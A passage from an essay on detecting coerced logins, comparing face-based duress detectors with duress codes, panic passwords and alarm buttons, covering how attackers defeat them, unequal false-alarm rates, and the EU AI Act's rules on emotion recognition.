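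If the guard dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 80 percent of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 7 true ones remain for a stronger response. These rates are guesses, and probably optimistic. The guard works from much the same picture as the detector, so his errors won't be independent of the detector's. With so few real cases, he also gets as little feedback as the TSA's officers did at airports.

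### Signals that the user sends on purpose

A duress code avoids much of this problem because people who aren't under duress rarely enter it. Suppose 6 of the 10 coerced employees remember and enter a second PIN that serves as the code, and one normal login in 100,000 includes it by mistake. The million logins then produce 6 true alarms and 10 false ones. The code misses 4 coerced employees, but 38 percent of its alarms are true.

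Nobody knows how many coerced people would use a duress code. Congress asked the FTC to study emergency PINs for cash machines, and the staff found that no bank had installed them. In the best-known version, which the FTC describes as an urban legend, a customer with the PIN 1234 summons the police by typing 4321. An inventor patented such a system in 1998 but found no buyers, even when he offered banks in Kansas a free trial.

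Reversing the PIN doesn't work as a duress code for the one four-digit PIN in a hundred that reads the same in both directions. The inventor therefore added further rules, under which 2222 becomes 3333 and 4334 becomes 3443. The banks worried more that a frightened customer might struggle to recall her PIN backwards and appear to be stalling, and Bank of America pointed out that its PINs can have up to 12 digits. The FTC found no evidence for or against this danger.

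A duress PIN is also no use once the victim has taken out the money, and some research cited in the report indicates that most robberies at cash machines happen after that point. The staff doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs, but said they could not draw a definite conclusion from the evidence.

Some of these objections apply less to a company door. The employer controls the whole system, can choose a code that is easier than a reversed PIN, and can hold drills. The drills would have to be repeated. The FTC also cites a warning that owners of burglar alarms confuse their duress code with the normal one and don't realise that armed police are on the way.

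An alarm button is easier to use than a code but easier to press for no good reason. In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo put emergency buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California. The buttons produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove them. In a Pennsylvania borough with one such button, most of the people who pressed it thought it would call customer service. The manufacturer later changed the button to work only after a customer inserts a card, and says this greatly reduced false alarms. It advises people to wait until the robber has left before pressing the button.

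Customers of Taiwan's Cathay United Bank can pick up a phone at more than 5,500 cash machines and press 5 for the national anti-fraud line, according to UDN's *國泰世華防詐服務再升級 全台逾5,500台ATM附掛電話* (2026). This suits someone who has begun to doubt a caller's story, but not someone being watched by an attacker, who would see them make the call.

The emergency finger that Matthew and Anderson propose for fingerprint readers needs hardly any extra equipment, but the attacker may react badly if he notices Alice using, say, her thumb instead of her index finger. *Duress Codes for Fingerprint Access Control* (Schneier, 2017) discusses a version for phones in which one finger disables the fingerprint reader and another erases the phone.

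A finger is harder to keep secret than a code, though, because anyone who has stood behind Alice in the morning may know which finger she uses, while she can cover a keypad with her hand. Alice has no second face to register, so a door that recognises faces would need a keypad, a gesture or some other way for her to send the duress signal.

People seem to want duress codes for important systems. *The password you hope you never use* surveyed 281 people, who saw uses for duress passwords in critical institutions and in personal accounts such as banking. The survey asked about perceptions, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave under threat.

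### When the coercer knows the scheme

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, but not the passwords, and can watch what the victim types. He can also make her log in several times with different passwords. He can make her write down all the passwords she knows, and then he can choose one at random.

Which of these attacks works depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose Alice has two codes that open the door, a normal code and a panic code that also sends a silent alarm. If the attacker wants to avoid any alarm, demanding a second, different code is a mistake, because one of the two must be the panic code. Choosing at random from her written list gives him a 50 percent chance of avoiding the alarm. With three panic codes and one normal code, his chance falls to 25 percent.

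A repeated demand succeeds when the attacker needs only one normal result. In Clark and Hengartner's example, a cash machine issues marked banknotes after a panic PIN. The robber makes the victim withdraw money with both the normal PIN and the panic PIN, so one of the two bundles is unmarked.

One proposed remedy is to lock the account for a while whenever someone enters two different valid PINs within a set time. The lock must not depend on which PIN came first, or the robber could work out which one was real. But a robber who knows that the victim used her normal PIN shortly before he approached her can still infer from a lock that she has just used the panic PIN.

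Locking doesn't help against an attacker who can wait, such as an employer who pressures a worker over an online vote. Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words for this case, with any other five dictionary words serving as a panic password. The victim can then invent as many panic passwords as the attacker demands. A typing error will often produce a non-word, which the system rejects instead of treating it as a sign of panic.

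Repeated demands are also the main threat to systems that appear to comply but give only limited access. If a panic password opens false records, the attacker can demand another password and compare the results. Changing the false records each time would help, but they would have to look plausible, and Clark and Hengartner leave the general problem unsolved. They also call for user studies, because these schemes are useful only if people can remember them when frightened.

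The man can evade a detector of involuntary signs by standing out of the camera's view, threatening Alice by phone or waiting until she has logged in normally. The FTC expected robbers to respond similarly to emergency PINs, by moving to other machines or approaching customers after the withdrawal.

Research on attacks against classifiers gives little reason to be confident that a detector would stay accurate when people try to beat it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting images altered to fool a neural network, and defeated all ten with attacks designed around them. Later studies of other defences have mostly had similar results. A detector used at a door should therefore be tested against people who know how it works and are trying to beat it. A detection rate measured on volunteers who make no such effort is closer to an upper limit.

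An attacker can also provoke false alarms until nobody trusts the system. For example, an accomplice at a busy entrance could set them off by walking close behind employees every morning until the guards stopped looking. Oakland's police gave up after 500 false alarms, and there was no sign that anyone had caused those on purpose.

Automatic threshold adjustment makes this easier. Suppose the system sets its threshold so that the top 1 percent of scores raise alarms. If the accomplice can make 1 percent of logins score higher than a typical coerced login, those logins will take up all the alarms, and the typical coerced login will no longer raise one. The operator should therefore investigate a sudden rise in alarms before raising the threshold. Duress codes are harder to exploit this way because the accomplice would need a valid code.

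### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates for a few people. Suppose 495 of 500 employees have a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, and the other five have a rate of 50 percent because their eyes are naturally wide or their faces often look tense. The overall rate is still about 1 percent. If each employee logs in 250 times a year, a typical employee causes about one false alarm a year, while each of the five causes 125.

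Comparing each person with her own past logins and giving her a personal threshold can equalize false alarm rates but may make detection rates unequal. In the earlier example, the gap between Alice's eyelids had a standard deviation of 0.3 mm and widened by 1.2 mm on one morning. Suppose fear also widens Carol's gap by 1.2 mm, but her gap varies twice as much from day to day. If their measurements follow bell curves and each threshold gives 1 percent false alarms, the detector catches Alice about 95 percent of the time and Carol about 37 percent. Nobody would notice this difference without recordings of both of them under duress.

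Results from face-reading software have differed between demographic groups as well as between individuals. In a 2018 study of photographs of professional basketball players, Lauren Rhue found that two commercial emotion recognition programs both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported for NIST in 2019 that false matches in face recognition were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. Neither study tested duress detection, but a company would have to check its own detector for such differences, especially if an alarm brings armed police.

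### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act regulates only some duress detectors. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. The Act's introduction lists anger, sadness and shame among the emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also excludes the detection of an obvious expression or movement, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

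The Act doesn't mention duress, which is a situation rather than an emotion. But a system that looks for fear in Alice's face to conclude that someone is threatening her does infer an emotion. A developer might train a network to output only "coerced" or "not coerced" and argue that it never infers fear. I doubt this argument would succeed if the network works only because coerced people look afraid. A system that judges whether she is willing could also fall under the definition because it infers an intention. A duress code, or a sensor that only measures how close together two people are standing, should fall outside it.

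Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, "safety" means protecting life and health, not protecting an employer's property against theft or fraud. A silent alarm that sends help to Alice is therefore more likely to qualify for the exception than a vault that stays shut when an employee is afraid. The guidelines also require such a system to be necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to show if only one in 1,100 alarms were real. The ban doesn't cover bank customers at a cash machine.

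An emotion recognition system that is not banned is still "high-risk". Its provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer has to inform workers before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed an amendment that postpones them to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

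A separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them still applies from 2 August 2026. Systems that the law permits for detecting or preventing crime are exempt, subject to safeguards, but an ordinary employer may not be able to rely on this exemption. If it can't, staff at Alice's door would know about the detector, and an attacker could learn of it from any of them.
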